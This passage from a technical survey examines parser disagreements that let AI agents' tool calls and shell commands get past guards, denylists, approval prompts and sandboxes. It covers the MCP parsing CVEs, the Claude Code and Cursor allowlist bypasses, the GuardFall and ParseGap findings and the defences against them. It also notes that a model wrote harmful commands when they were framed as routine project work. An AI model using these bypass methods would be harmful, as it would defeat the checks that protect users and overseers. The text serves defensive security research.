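Real MCP software had similar flaws before the study. In February 2026, the US National Vulnerability Database published *CVE-2026-27896*, a flaw in the official MCP kit for Go. The kit used Go's original JSON package, so it accepted field names with the wrong capitalisation even though the message standard requires exact names. A security filter checking for the exact name could miss a field that the kit then used. The flaw had a severity score of 7.0 out of 10 and was classified as an "Interpretation Conflict".

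The developers fixed it in version 1.3.1 by switching to another JSON parser. That parser matched capitalisation correctly but ignored a null character, which is normally invisible, at the end of a field name. A second copy of a field with a null character added to its name could therefore replace the first, even though other software would treat the two as different fields.

Francesco Lacerenza of the security company Doyensec reported this second flaw. OSV's *GHSA-q382-vc8q-7jhj* (2026), a March record in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, gives it a severity of 8.2, higher than that of the flaw the new parser was meant to fix. The parser's developers corrected the rule, and version 1.4.1 of the MCP kit includes the correction.

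The kit's developers made reasonable repairs each time, but the first replaced one set of parsing rules with another. In the later study, the faulty version of the replacement parser disagreed with every other deployed parser on keys ending in a null character. Testing only for the original capitalisation problem wouldn't have found the disagreement.

### A gateway that rewrote the call

In May 2026, GitLab's *GHSA-4gph-2hhr-5mwg* described a related flaw in Envoy AI Gateway, which passes MCP messages between agents and tool servers. The gateway accepted an incorrectly capitalised field, whose value could replace the one in the correct field. It then wrote a new message containing only the replacement value.

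This made the flaw harder to contain further along the path. The Go kit itself received the ambiguous message, but here a strict tool server would receive an ordinary message with no duplicate or misspelled field left to reject. An earlier guard might have approved the original message for one tool, and the server would run another.

The flaw's recorded severity is low (3.7), on the assumption that an attack would be difficult and have a limited effect. The actual effect depends on the tools behind the gateway, since calling the wrong weather service is less serious than calling a tool that deletes accounts. Version 0.6.0 fixed the flaw.

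Similar disagreements remained in other software in November. By then, Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz had sent nine private reports to eight projects, including some about three deployed products whose checks treated capitalisation differently from their actions.

### Why the log and the approver can both be wrong

In the study's attacks, the audit log recorded the guard's reading of the tool call. Someone investigating the cancelled airline reservation would therefore find only a valid approval for the user to cancel their own booking, with no record of the cancellation that actually took place.

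Call IDs don't necessarily solve this. In one of the tests with altered IDs, the log showed that the guard had allowed an ID, and the executor ran the forbidden deletion under the same ID. MCP's security guidance recommends logging tool use, but it doesn't specify which component's version of the call to record. Recording the executor's version as well would expose the difference, though only after the call had run.

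A person who approves tool calls relies on the confirmation software to display them correctly. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) recommends showing users a tool's inputs before sending them to the server. This can stop users from accidentally sharing private data, but not from approving a call that the executor parses differently from the software that displayed it.

Showing the raw JSON isn't a reliable remedy, because a repeated name is easy to miss in a long call and few people can read escaped characters at a glance. A box that displays only the arguments in the approved schema leaves out any argument that a malicious server has added. The user might approve what looks like a request to read a file without learning that the call also contains their email address.

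Other approval failures happen because someone changes a call after a person has reviewed it. Software can detect the change by comparing hashes of the call from before and after approval. But if the guard and the executor parse the same bytes differently, the hashes will match even though the executor runs a call that nobody approved.

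## Why do command checks in coding agents disagree with the shell?

A coding agent's most powerful tool usually takes a single argument, a line of text for the computer's command shell. Even if every JSON parser agrees on that text, the shell parses it again before running anything. A check on the text is therefore a prediction about what the shell will do, and the prediction is often wrong. Li (2026), in *ParseGap*, counted 171 public security advisories about ways to bypass such checks between July 2025 and October 2026. The advisories covered eleven agents, but 113 concerned OpenClaw alone.

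### From a line of text to a running program

An operating system such as Linux starts a program with a list of arguments, and a shell such as Bash makes that list from a line of text. Bash splits the line into words, keeping quoted text together. It replaces variables with their values, then splits those values at spaces unless the variable was inside double quotes. It also replaces wildcards such as `*.txt` with the names of matching files. Finally, it removes the quotation marks, so the program never receives them.

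Suppose a folder contains a file called "meeting notes.txt", and the variable `NOTE` holds that name. The command `cat` displays files.

| Line of text | What `cat` tries to open |
|---|---|
| `cat meeting notes.txt` | two files, `meeting` and `notes.txt` |
| `cat "meeting notes.txt"` | one file, `meeting notes.txt` |
| `cat $NOTE` | two files, `meeting` and `notes.txt` |
| `cat "$NOTE"` | one file, `meeting notes.txt` |

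A check that splits the second line at every space finds two file names, each with a stray quotation mark, and neither file exists. The last two lines don't contain the file name. To find it, the check would need the value `NOTE` has when the command runs, and an earlier command may have changed that value.

All eight agents that Li tested, including OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI, parse the command text with their own software and then send the original text to a shell. The program that the shell starts also interprets its arguments. A word after an option may be that option's value or a file name, depending on the program's own rules.

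### Lists that leave commands out

Many agents check each command against a denylist of commands that must never run and an allowlist of commands that can run without asking the user. Anything else goes to the user for approval or, in some agents, to a second model. Chen and Lin (2026) point out in *One Goal, Many Commands* that users approve 93% of these requests, so blocking dangerous commands falls mostly to the denylist.

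One study measures how completely a denylist blocks an operation, such as reading a file. The list blocks the operation fully if it blocks every command that can perform it, and is fragile if it blocks only some of them. One real list blocked six commands that display files containing passwords and other settings, but other standard commands can display the same files.

Chen and Lin collected 1,709 denylists from GitHub projects that use Claude Code, Codex or OpenCode. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to read each command's documentation and suggest ways to perform seven file operations: reading, writing, creating, deleting, copying, and changing permissions or ownership. They then ran every suggestion in a sandbox. To test reading, they put a random string in a file and checked whether it appeared in the command's output. The model had up to five rounds to repair a failed suggestion, and they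 counted only the suggestions that worked.

Among the lists that blocked an operation at all, between 69.0% and 98.6% were fragile, depending on the operation. The true rates may be higher because the model probably missed some commands. Completing the lists by hand isn't realistic, since blocking every way to read a file would take 217 more commands on average.

The definition relies on a guess about what each list is for. Someone who blocks the usual deletion command may only want to prevent a common accident. A list that leaves out dozens of obscure alternatives can do that well, but it would still count as fragile under this definition.

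An incomplete list is a different problem from a parser differential. Chen and Lin assumed that the agent matches every command against its list perfectly, so their figures don't include errors from misreading commands. One way to tell the two problems apart is to give the check the exact arguments the program will receive. If the check still approves a forbidden action, the list is incomplete, and if it now refuses, it had misread the original text.

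### Ten agents, four kinds of failure

*GuardFall*, a June 2026 survey by the security company Adversa AI, tested eleven open-source agents and found ten of them exploitable. The researchers ran each agent's own checking code on a set of commands, then tried attacks on the working agents with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model. The ten agents failed in quite different ways, although Adversa AI calls the problem a "universal shell injection vulnerability".

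| Protection | Agents | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns matched against the raw text | Hermes, OpenCode, Goose | Bash changes the text after the check |
| Text split into words before matching | Roo Code, Cline (optional mode) | The check missed some nested commands and harmful options |
| A person approves the commands | Aider, Plandex, Open Interpreter | A setting turns the approval off |
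| Commands run in a disposable container | OpenHands, SWE-agent | A documented "local" mode runs them directly on the computer |

Only the first five agents had a check that could misread a command, and their two designs performed very differently. Goose's raw-text patterns missed 22 of 23 test commands and OpenCode's missed all 16, while Roo Code missed 4 of 18 and Cline missed 2 of 13.

An attack also required the model to write the harmful command and the agent to be running without human approval or outside its container. Sonnet 4.6 refused to write the command when asked directly, but often complied when the command looked like a routine part of a project. Adversa AI argues that neither condition is unusual, because automated build systems have nobody present to approve anything.

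The eleventh agent, Continue, splits the text much as Bash does, examines commands nested inside other commands, and asks the user whenever a variable appears. In its default mode, it blocked or asked about all 24 attacks in the live test, but in automatic mode, which discards most of those questions, 18 ran or would have run.

When Li replayed recordings of real coding sessions, Continue stopped to ask about 384 of 564 steps that only read data. That many questions about harmless steps give a developer a strong reason to turn on automatic mode. Continue's maintainers had archived the project by November 2026, so its design may now matter more as an example than as a product.

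### Predicting effects from syntax

Claude Code used to run certain "read-only" commands without asking, after checking them against text patterns meant to block dangerous options. In *Pwning Claude Code in 8 Different Ways*, RyotaK (2026) found eight ways to get past those patterns and run arbitrary commands. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025), the official record of the flaw, a reliable attack required getting untrusted text into Claude Code's context.

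In four of the eight, the patterns didn't cover every dangerous feature of the permitted programs. The other four were parsing differences. For example, one pattern treated every option of a program as taking a value. Some options take none, so the check treated the next word as a value while the program treated it as a command.

The common fault was inferring a command's effects from its spelling. Anthropic fixed the flaws in version 1.0.93 by replacing a list of forbidden forms with a list of permitted ones. This is safer because Claude Code now asks before running a form that nobody anticipated. However, its auto mode still had a built-in denylist when Chen and Lin examined it. The list was meant to identify programs that can run arbitrary code so that a second model could judge them, but it omitted at least one that every Unix-like system includes. Chen and Lin reported the omission to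 Anthropic.

### Ignoring the environment

The command `date` prints the current time. The same command prints a different hour in Tokyo and London because it reads the time zone from the environment, a set of named values that a shell passes to every program it starts. Many developer tools read more important settings from the environment, including which other programs to start.

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, ran some of the shell's own commands without approval, even when the user's allowlist was empty. *The Agent Security Paradox* (Lisichkin, 2026) showed that an attacker could use these commands to change the environment so that an ordinary command run later, such as `git branch`, behaved differently. Some variants needed no approval. In the others, the user approved a command whose text was accurate and harmless, but it ran the attacker's code because of an environment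 change that Cursor had never displayed.

The approved text didn't contain the problem, so no parser could have found it there. A check has to track the effects of earlier commands or start each command in a known environment.

MITRE's *Cursor has a Terminal Tool Allowlist Bypass via Environment Variables* (2026) gives the flaw, CVE-2026-22708, a severity of 7.2 out of 10 and lists version 2.3 as fixed. Cursor now asks for approval of any command that its parser can't classify. Its new security guidance discourages relying on allowlists and describes Cursor's own as "best-effort". The fix took about five months from the first report in August 2025.

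### Commands that change by accident

A command can also change on its way to the shell without an attack. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, studied 47,828 shell calls that Claude Code and Codex made on Windows during 261 working sessions at one company. Because rerunning old commands would have been dangerous, the researchers started the shell as the agent would and recorded the text that arrived without executing it. They compared this text with the original using the shell's own parser, so they didn't count changes that didn't affect the meaning.

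Claude Code's Bash tool changed 12.0% of the 7,491 "exposed" calls, which contained a pair of backslashes, a block of embedded text or at least 1,000 characters. It changed no other Bash calls, so the rate across all 32,259 was about 2.8%.

Most of the damage came from the Windows version of Bash, which merged pairs of backslashes before parsing the command. For example, `echo C:\\reports` should print `C:\reports`. After the merge, Bash receives `echo C:\reports`, treats the remaining backslash as an escape character, and prints `C:reports`. Of the 663 calls that ran with merged backslashes, 535 did the wrong thing without reporting an error. Bash also cut off very long commands, which usually caused an error.

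A guard that reads the command before these steps approves text that the shell may never receive. Yang and colleagues didn't measure how often the changes to the command would have altered a guard's decision.

The agent is likely to draw the wrong conclusion too. Of 426 calls that failed with a Bash or Python parsing error, 306 had been correct when the model wrote them. The error messages pointed to a fault in the text, so the agent often rewrote a correct command. Models also make quoting mistakes. In *QuoteBench* (2026), a test of single Bash commands, six hosted models scored between 85.7% and 98.0%.

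Linux had much less of this problem. Commands that an agent passed to Bash as a single argument arrived intact in every test, including 161,214 Codex calls from outside the main study. Commands changed when the agent's software escaped them, split them, or typed them into an interactive terminal, where features such as autocomplete altered the text.

The researchers fixed the problem in Claude Code by saving each risky command in a file and having Bash read the file, so the text bypassed the faulty step. This protected all 227 calls that would otherwise have changed during the trial and added about 4 milliseconds per call.

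### What better parsing can and can't fix

A check that parses Bash's grammar is clearly better than one that searches for patterns. Li tested 405 commands that used unusual syntax to make Bash break a read-only policy. Roo Code and Cline, which have simpler parsers, allowed 55.8% and 44.0% of them. Five agents that build a full syntax tree allowed between 1.5% and 4.0%. Qwen Code also builds one but allowed 54.6%, because a user's allow rule could override the warning its parser could raise about nested commands.

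Full parsers have bugs too. Mistral Vibe and Gemini CLI used versions of the same parsing library, and a flaw in it made both miss a second command in certain two-line inputs. Neither agent's deny rules could block a command that its parser had missed.

Even a check that parses a command perfectly can miss what the program will do. Some programs that normally just display information can write a file or start another program when given certain arguments. Li tried 55 such commands, all using programs that the policy permitted, and every agent allowed some. Continue allowed 9 and Qwen Code allowed 47. Mistral Vibe had special checks for 15 programs but still allowed 20 of the commands.

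### Running programs without a shell

An agent can bypass the shell by giving the operating system a program name and a list of arguments, so nothing expands variables or removes quotation marks after the check. Li built ShellPlan, which parses a limited form of Bash once, checks the result and runs exactly what it checked. It allowed none of 4,174 attack commands under a read-only policy.

Removing the shell wasn't enough to prevent the misuse of permitted programs. An early version without rules for individual programs allowed 32 of 55 such commands. The finished version has rules for 20 programs and also checks a project's Git settings, because those can make Git start other software. It can't provide similar guarantees for a program such as pytest, which runs whatever tests the project contains.

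The limited grammar also rejects ordinary commands. In 48 recorded sessions, ShellPlan accepted 343 of 456 read-only steps. In 12 sessions from the agent OpenHands, it accepted none of 108, because every command began by changing to the project's folder. Li suggests that tracking the current folder would fix this.

Passing arguments separately is less dependable on Windows because Windows gives a new program one line of text, which the program splits itself. Yang and colleagues found 297 calls in which an older version of PowerShell, Microsoft's shell, damaged the call at this step. In 127 of them, the program received the wrong number of arguments.

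### Sandboxes

An operating-system sandbox limits which files and network connections a program can use, without having to predict what a command will do from its text. In Li's tests, Codex's read-only sandbox prevented lasting file changes in all 55 cases of misused programs.

However, Codex ran a command without the sandbox if it matched one of the user's allow rules, even when the user had selected read-only mode. This would have left 39 of the same 55 commands unconfined. An allow rule could reasonably mean "run this without asking", but a user would hardly expect it to override read-only mode. Li reported the problem to OpenAI on November 22, 2026, with the usual 90 days to fix it before full details become public.

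Coding agents also have to change files to be useful. With writing enabled, Codex's sandbox protected Git's internal files and everything outside the project, but allowed all 20 other changes that Li tried inside the project. This policy is intentional, but it doesn't separate wanted deletions from unwanted ones. Sandboxes can also have flaws. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, cites one from 2024 in widely used container software that let a program escape to the host computer.

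The security companies disagree about what to do. Lisichkin wants agents to abandon allowlists and run everything in isolation. Adversa AI considers isolation sound only when the workspace is disposable, and wants a better check for agents that work on a developer's own files. *CARE* (2026) proposes a command checker to supplement a sandbox, not replace it.

Li's results favour using both a command check and a sandbox, and keeping them independent so that approving a command never loosens the sandbox. The sandbox protects everything outside the project even when the check is wrong, while the check can prompt the user about damage inside the project that the sandbox has to permit. It is harder to say how much a check adds to a working sandbox. Rashidi reviewed 39 papers on the subject and found that researchers almost never compare isolation and access control on the same benchmark.

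## How are these disagreements found by testing?

Researchers usually find these disagreements through differential testing, which means giving several programs the same inputs and comparing the results. Testing one program at a time isn't enough. In the example of the repeated order limit, each parser would pass its own test, and only comparing their results would reveal the problem.

### Certificates built from spare parts

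Differential testing also helps when nobody knows the right answer in advance. *Using Frankencerts for Automated Adversarial Testing of Certificate Validation in SSL/TLS Implementations* (Brubaker, Jana and colleagues, 2014) applied it to the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. A browser must check a certificate's dates, its permitted uses and the chain of authorities that signed it.

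The researchers tested nine software libraries and six browsers. Random data was useless as input because a program rejects it before reaching the checks they wanted to test. They collected 243,246 real certificates from the internet and used them to assemble new ones, with most fields each copied from a randomly chosen certificate. These "frankencerts" were correctly formatted but often combined features in ways that no real certificate did.

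The researchers still needed a way to judge the results. Nobody could label millions of certificates by hand, and a program that labelled them would be another certificate checker with its own bugs. So they used the libraries to check each other. All the libraries should apply the same rules, so if one accepts a certificate and another rejects it, at least one is probably wrong.

A script grouped the certificates by how the libraries responded to them. If one library accepted a certificate, a second rejected it with error 34 and a third with error 1, the certificate went into a group labelled 0-34-1. More than eight million frankencerts produced 208 patterns of disagreement, which the researchers traced to 15 causes by reading the source code. One cause let anyone with a certain old type of certificate impersonate any website to programs that used the MatrixSSL library.

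A disagreement doesn't show which program is wrong, and the majority can be wrong. For example, most of the libraries rejected one unusual certificate chain that the standard permitted. Only GnuTLS and MatrixSSL accepted it, and MatrixSSL did so because it ignored the relevant rule.

### Pairs of web servers

The certificate tests mainly looked for inputs that one program accepted and another rejected. In request smuggling, both servers accept the request but disagree about where it ends. *T-Reqs* (Jabiyev, Sprecher and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool for finding such cases. The tool generates web requests from a grammar, alters them, sends each one to two servers and compares the responses.

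According to The Daily Swig's *A new tool discovers novel HTTP request smuggling techniques*, researchers tested pairs of 10 popular servers and proxies. Earlier work had concentrated on the two headers that mark a request's length, but they altered every part of the request and found many new vulnerabilities. Kaan Onarlioglu, one of the researchers, said that even flawless servers could be vulnerable to smuggling when combined.

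Testers can miss a disagreement if they compare only what servers output. *The HTTP Garden* (2024) points out that some vulnerabilities can't be detected from a gateway's output alone, and its system also examines how the servers behind the gateway interpret each request. Similarly, a guard on tool calls may base its decision on one value and then forward the original bytes unchanged, so its output looks normal. The tester therefore has to record the value the guard used.

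### The tool-call harness

To find the tool-call differences described earlier, Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz built a harness, a program that runs other programs under controlled conditions. It works in four steps.

First, a generator writes inputs that all call one small tool with three arguments: an action, a path and a count. It produces ordinary calls as controls, then makes changes such as repeating a key or altering its capitalisation. It uses a fixed random seed so that other researchers can recreate the same inputs.

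Second, a small wrapper passes the raw bytes of each input to one of 17 configurations, of which 12 parse arguments and five check them against a schema. Fifteen of the configurations run deployed code unchanged, and the other two isolate a single behaviour, such as filling in default values. For one official MCP kit, the wrapper starts the kit's server and sends it a call, because testing only the kit's JSON library would have missed any conversion the kit performs afterwards.

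Third, each wrapper returns either a rejection or the call as the component parsed it, written in a common form. This form sorts the keys, so key order doesn't count as a difference, and labels every value with its type, so the number 14 stays distinct from the text "14".

Finally, a comparator sorts each pair of results into one of three categories. It doesn't parse anything, because that would add another parser's reading to the comparison. Two imaginary parsers in the library's loan system could produce all three outcomes:

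| Arguments | First parser | Second parser | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `{"days": 14}` | the number 14 | the number 14 | agree |
| `{"days": 14, "days": 30}` | the number 14 | the number 30 | disagree |
| `{"days": "14"}` | the number 14 | rejected | split |

The number of comparisons grows faster than the number of parsers. With *n* parsers, the number of pairs is

*n*(*n* − 1)/2

Eleven parsers make 55 pairs, and a twelfth would add 11 more. The number of test runs grows more slowly, because each parser has to process each input only once. Running 22 inputs through 11 parsers takes 242 runs, and a computer can make the resulting 1,210 comparisons almost instantly.

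Explaining the results takes longer, though many disagreements share a cause. Two design choices accounted for all 43 pairs that differed on repeated or disguised keys, much as 15 causes accounted for the 208 certificate patterns. Documentation can also narrow the search. Under the JavaScript standard, the language's parser keeps the last copy of a repeated key, so any guard that keeps the first will disagree with any tool that uses that parser.

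Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz published the harness but left out the wrappers and inputs for components whose developers hadn't yet resolved their vulnerability reports.

### Test documents for file ingestion

A PDF has many more features than a JSON object, so choosing what to test is harder. For their study of PDFs that look different to people than to models, Liu and Ming started from the Arlington PDF Model, a set of machine-readable tables that list the objects a PDF can contain and the values each allows. They used a language model to search the tables for places where two programs might reasonably behave differently, and required it to quote the table entry behind each suggestion.

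The researchers treated these suggestions as guesses and tested them on real software. They made 532 groups of test files, and 154 groups produced different images or different text in at least two open-source programs, including 72 in which the text differed. Many of these had the same underlying cause, so the researchers merged them. They kept only cases in which the page looked stable and one identifiable feature explained the wrong text, which left the 25 gaps reported earlier.

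The first comparison probably removed some real problems, because it dropped cases where every program extracted the same text from a page, even if that text was wrong. Liu and Ming don't claim that the list is complete.

#### Identifying software with harmless markers

Each of the 25 basic test files contains a marker, a meaningless string unique to that file. If the marker appears in the extracted text, the tester knows the software followed the path under test. The marker doesn't need to contain an instruction to the model or a believable false claim.

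Different programs also damage markers in different ways, and the damage can help identify the program. Liu and Ming used two documents to distinguish seven PDF loaders available in LangChain, a popular framework for building AI applications. The first displayed "LARK-27" and hid the extra characters "XQ9" beside it. The second displayed "ABC" in a font that lacked the usual table of letters. Four of the loaders returned the following:

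| Loader | Text from the first document | Text from the second document |
|---|---|---|
| PyPDF | LARK-27XQ9 | the font's internal names for the letter shapes |
| PyMuPDF | LARK-27XQ9 | CAB |
| Docling | XQ9LARK-27 | the font's internal names for the letter shapes |
| Unstructured | LARK-27X | ABC |

The first document can't distinguish PyPDF from PyMuPDF, and the second can't distinguish PyPDF from Docling, but the two together distinguish all four parsers. A four-page document based on four of the gaps distinguished all 16 PDF processing stacks in the main study.

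This works less well on a commercial service, which may clean up the text or combine several programs. Adobe's desktop reader and its online extraction service had different sets of gaps, so the company's name doesn't reliably predict a product's gaps. In one test, Kimi's web chat showed that it was using a library called PyPDF2 but gave an answer inconsistent with that library's output. A marker can reveal how a service reads a document, which is usually what an auditor needs to know, but it can't identify the exact library and version.

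### Writing the same action in different forms

Differential testing gives several programs the same bytes. In *TOOLROSETTA*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) instead gave each of several language-model guards the same action in different forms. Developers usually train and test such guards on calls written in JSON, but coding agents often write their actions as Python code or shell commands.

A loan renewal could take these forms:

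| Form | Action |
|---|---|
| JSON | `renew_loan` with the arguments `{"title": "Café Europa", "days": 14}` |
| Python | `renew_loan(title="Café Europa", days=14)` |
| Shell | `renew_loan --title "Café Europa" --days 14` |

The main test used 1,220 steps from AgentDojo's simulated office tasks and 718 from AgentHarm, a set of harmful requests to agents. Each step was already labeled safe or unsafe. A program rewrote each step's action in Python and shell form, then parsed each version back and compared it with the original tool name and arguments. Every version matched, so the original labels still applied. The user's request and the earlier conversation stayed the same, and nobody ran any of the actions.

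A language model may change its verdict after a trivial edit, or even when it receives the same input twice. The researchers therefore used two placebos. One added a space after the action. The other left the action unchanged but added a Python tool to the list of available tools, because the Python form needed that tool too. For each new form, the researchers subtracted the share of verdicts that changed under the matching placebo from the share that changed under the form. TS-Guard changed 19.4% of its AgentDojo verdicts under the shell form, which was 15.6 percentage points more than under the matching placebo.

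The study's eleven guards include a second version of Gemini 3.8 Flash that didn't receive the user's request. The table shows how often the other ten blocked harmless AgentDojo actions. The first five are specialised guards and the rest are general-purpose models.

| Guard | Harmless actions blocked in JSON | Change in Python form (points) | Change in shell form (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safiron | 16% | +5.1 | +47.1 |
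| AgentDoG | 63% | +18.7 | +29.8 |
| ShieldAgent | 40% | +13.4 | +26.8 |
| TS-Guard | 8% | +5.3 | +21.2 |
| StepGuard | 4% | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8% | 0.0 | +2.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28% | +0.8 | +1.5 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 34% | +0.6 | +1.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 35% | −0.7 | −0.8 |

Four of the five specialised guards blocked far more harmless actions in shell form. But the error rates of the two frontier models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, changed by no more than 3.4 points in Python or shell form across both sets of tasks.

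TS-Guard also caught 6.6 points more of the unsafe actions, so it might seem to have become more cautious without getting worse. Balanced accuracy helps to check this by giving equal weight to both kinds of action:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of unsafe actions blocked + share of safe actions allowed)

TS-Guard's score fell from 0.90 to 0.83, so it had become worse at telling safe actions from unsafe ones. Its false alarms rose by 37.8 points on ASB, a larger set of 4,826 steps that the researchers call TS-Guard's home benchmark.

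The results for Safiron, AgentDoG and ShieldAgent are harder to interpret. Their developers designed them to judge plans or whole sequences of actions, so the researchers had to adapt the test for them. They also performed poorly on the unchanged inputs, where AgentDoG had a 63% false alarm rate. The fairest comparison is between TS-Guard and StepGuard, which both judge single steps and come from the same research group. Only TS-Guard was sensitive to the form. StepGuard's training data contrasted different actions in the same situation, which may have helped, but the researchers say that five guards are too few to identify the cause.

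The shell form mainly caused false alarms rather than missed attacks. On AgentHarm, however, Nemotron's rate of blocking harmless actions fell by 5.8 points, and it still caught about as many harmful ones. The researchers describe Nemotron as more permissive, but it improved by these measures.

#### The agent's explanation

Each recorded step also included the agent's explanation of what it was about to do. Removing the explanation changed most guards' verdicts, but not in a consistent direction. Claude Sonnet 5 raised fewer false alarms on AgentDojo, where the explanation often repeated an injected instruction, while AgentDoG's false alarm rate rose by 11.9 points.

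When Gemini couldn't see the user's request, removing the explanation as well lowered the share of harmful actions it caught on AgentHarm by 4.4 points. Removing the explanation didn't lower that share when Gemini had the request. Gemini therefore seems to infer an action's purpose from the explanation when it has no better source. The researchers didn't repeat this test on the specialised guards.

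#### What the test covers

Demirkiran and Ernstberger also described each action in an ordinary sentence. These sentences had only a small effect on the guards that accept free text, and the other four guards couldn't process them.

About forty lines of code converted the Python and shell versions back into JSON before the guard received them. This restored the original verdicts, but only because the researchers had generated those versions from JSON. A real agent can write loops, variables and chains of commands that have no simple JSON equivalent.

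The test used only one style of Python and one style of shell command, and ran each guard once per form. It shows that a guard's score on JSON calls can be a poor guide to its behaviour in a coding agent, but the score could change by a quite different amount with the varied commands that agents write.

### Testing a working pipeline

A company needs to test only the components in its own product that check or act on the same data. It first needs a record of what each component received and how it interpreted it. For tool calls, the record should include both the guard's version and the executor's. For documents and images, it should include the extracted text and the resized image that the model receives. Researchers did this with resized images when they compared them bit by bit.

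The team can then replay saved inputs and compare the results. Generated inputs show what an attacker could exploit, while real files better indicate how often ordinary users will run into problems. In *Corpus-wide Analysis of Parser Behaviors via a Format Analysis Workbench* (2023), Menon and Woods showed that real files can be tested on a large scale. They ran 20 parsers on 1,040,628 PDFs in about 13 days, using four computers.

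In a sample of 10,000 of those files, 422 looked significantly different in one PDF program than in another. The workbench helps to explain these differences by searching for features that the affected files have in common. Many of the files contained fonts with incorrect labels. The workbench also found 24 polyglot files in a set of 10,000.

Parsers need to be retested after every library update. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz compared two consecutive versions of one Go parser and found that they disagreed on four of 22 inputs. The difference was an improvement, because the newer version contained a security fix, but a guard and an executor running different versions would still have disagreed. Menon and Woods's workbench can compare new results with saved expected results and highlight any changes.

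A team that relies on a hosted service may not know when the provider has updated it. Sending the same marker documents at regular intervals would reveal some changes, such as the one that stopped GPT-5.5 from repeating three kinds of hidden text.

### What a clean result can't rule out

Suppose a team replays 10,000 ordinary tool calls and finds no disagreement. If each call had a probability *p* of causing one, the chance of seeing none would be

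(1 − *p*)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰

This falls below 5% once *p* is greater than about 0.0003, so the team can be fairly confident that fewer than three in 10,000 similar calls cause a disagreement. The calculation doesn't apply to an attacker, who can deliberately choose an input that causes a disagreement, even if only one in a billion does.

Better tools keep finding disagreements that older ones missed. *Gudifu* (Jabiyev, Gavazzi and colleagues, 2024) searched the entire web request, using information from inside the proxies to guide the search, and found significantly more disagreements than earlier tools had. *The Silent Danger in HTTP* (Mu, Chen and colleagues) extended the search to servers' responses, which earlier tools had not covered.

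Some flaws stay hidden however many inputs a tester tries. If every program makes the same mistake, their results agree and the comparison reveals nothing. A generator can also leave out the kind of input that would expose a flaw. The frankencerts were all correctly formatted, so they missed a serious flaw in GnuTLS that only a malformed certificate could trigger.

Testing is also harder with hosted services because they often hide the model's raw output, as happened with seven of the ten models in the tool-call study. A company that runs its own model can save that output and check it.

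Finding a disagreement doesn't prove that it is dangerous, because the guard's decision may not depend on the value that the parsers read differently. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz checked this with three calls for each of their main attacks. A permitted call had to run, and an openly forbidden one had to fail. They then sent an ambiguous version of the forbidden call. If it ran, the parser difference had let through an action that the guard would otherwise have blocked.

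## Which defences remove the second reading?

A team that knows two components read an input differently can reject any input that allows more than one reading, rewrite the input in a canonical form, or parse it once and give the result to every later component. It can also compare two readings and stop if they differ. Otherwise, it can leave the second reading in place and limit the harm, for instance by running commands in a sandbox. It should limit the harm in any case, because a guard can read a call correctly and still approve something it shouldn't.

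### Five defences for tool calls

Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz compared five defences, assuming that the attacker knew how each one worked:

- **Strict validation:** the guard checks the arguments against the tool's schema.
- **Provider strict mode:** the company serving the model forces its output to match the schema.
- **Two parsers compared:** the guard parses the call twice and rejects it if the results differ.
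- **One parse at the guard:** the guard parses and checks the call, then forwards the original bytes.
- **Shared parse:** one component parses the bytes, and the guard and the executor both use the result.

The table shows how many attacks got through. For the last column, the researchers generated 7,412 inputs by combining changes to keys, values and numbers. The guard kept the first copy of a repeated key and the executor kept the last.

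| Defence | Repeated key (of 6) | Key ending in a null character (of 2) | Escaped file name (of 1) | Generated inputs (of 7,412) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 2 | 1 | 361 |
| Strict validation | 6 | 2 | 1 | 352 |
| Two settings of one parser compared | 0 | 2 | 1 | not reported |
| Two different parsers compared | 0 | 0 | 1 | not reported |
| One parse at the guard | 6 | 2 | 1 | 361 |
| Shared parse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

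Only 361 of the generated inputs worked with no defence, so 361 is the baseline for the other counts. The shared parse also let no inputs through with five other pairs of guard and executor.

Strict validation failed because the attacks were valid under the schema, so the guard accepted them and the executor then parsed the original bytes differently. Parsing once at the guard also failed. Unlike a shared parse, it still sends the executor the original bytes, which the executor has to parse again.

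Comparing parsers works only when the chosen parsers read the attacker's input differently. Two settings of Python's parser both treated a key ending in a null character as a separate name, so comparing them showed no difference. Adding the executor's Go parser revealed one. But the Go parser did not help with the airline attack, because it ignored capitalisation just as the guard did. No pair of parsers caught the escaped file name, because only the filter searching the raw text had misread it.

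Provider strict mode isn't in the table because it addresses a different problem. It makes the model supply every argument, which removes disagreements about default values. It doesn't stop a gateway from changing the call later or a malicious tool server from writing the schema.

The shared parse blocked none of the 1,120 ordinary calls collected from six commercial models. It filled in a missing default value in 200 of them.

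### Canonical forms and seals

Within one program, the guard and the tool can simply use the same object in memory. If they run on different computers, the call has to travel as bytes and the executor has to parse it again. This is safe only if the bytes leave the executor's parser no choices. The guard should therefore write a new message from the call it approved, in a canonical form such as the JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS). The library renewal from earlier might look like this:

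```
{"card":"9007199254740993","days":14,"title":"Café Europa"}
```

Each key appears once, the keys are in a fixed order, and the "é" is written as a character instead of an escape. The card number is now text, because some programs would change its last digit if they read it as a number. The library would have to change its schema to accept text there. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz recommend rejecting any number that changes when it is read and written again.

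Someone on the network could still alter the new message, so the guard adds a seal, which is a code computed from the call and its ID with a secret key that the guard shares with the executor. The executor checks the seal before parsing anything and runs the call only under that ID. It also seals its results so the agent can reject forged ones. The forbidden deletion from the earlier tests with altered IDs ran 10 of 18 times without seals and never ran with them.

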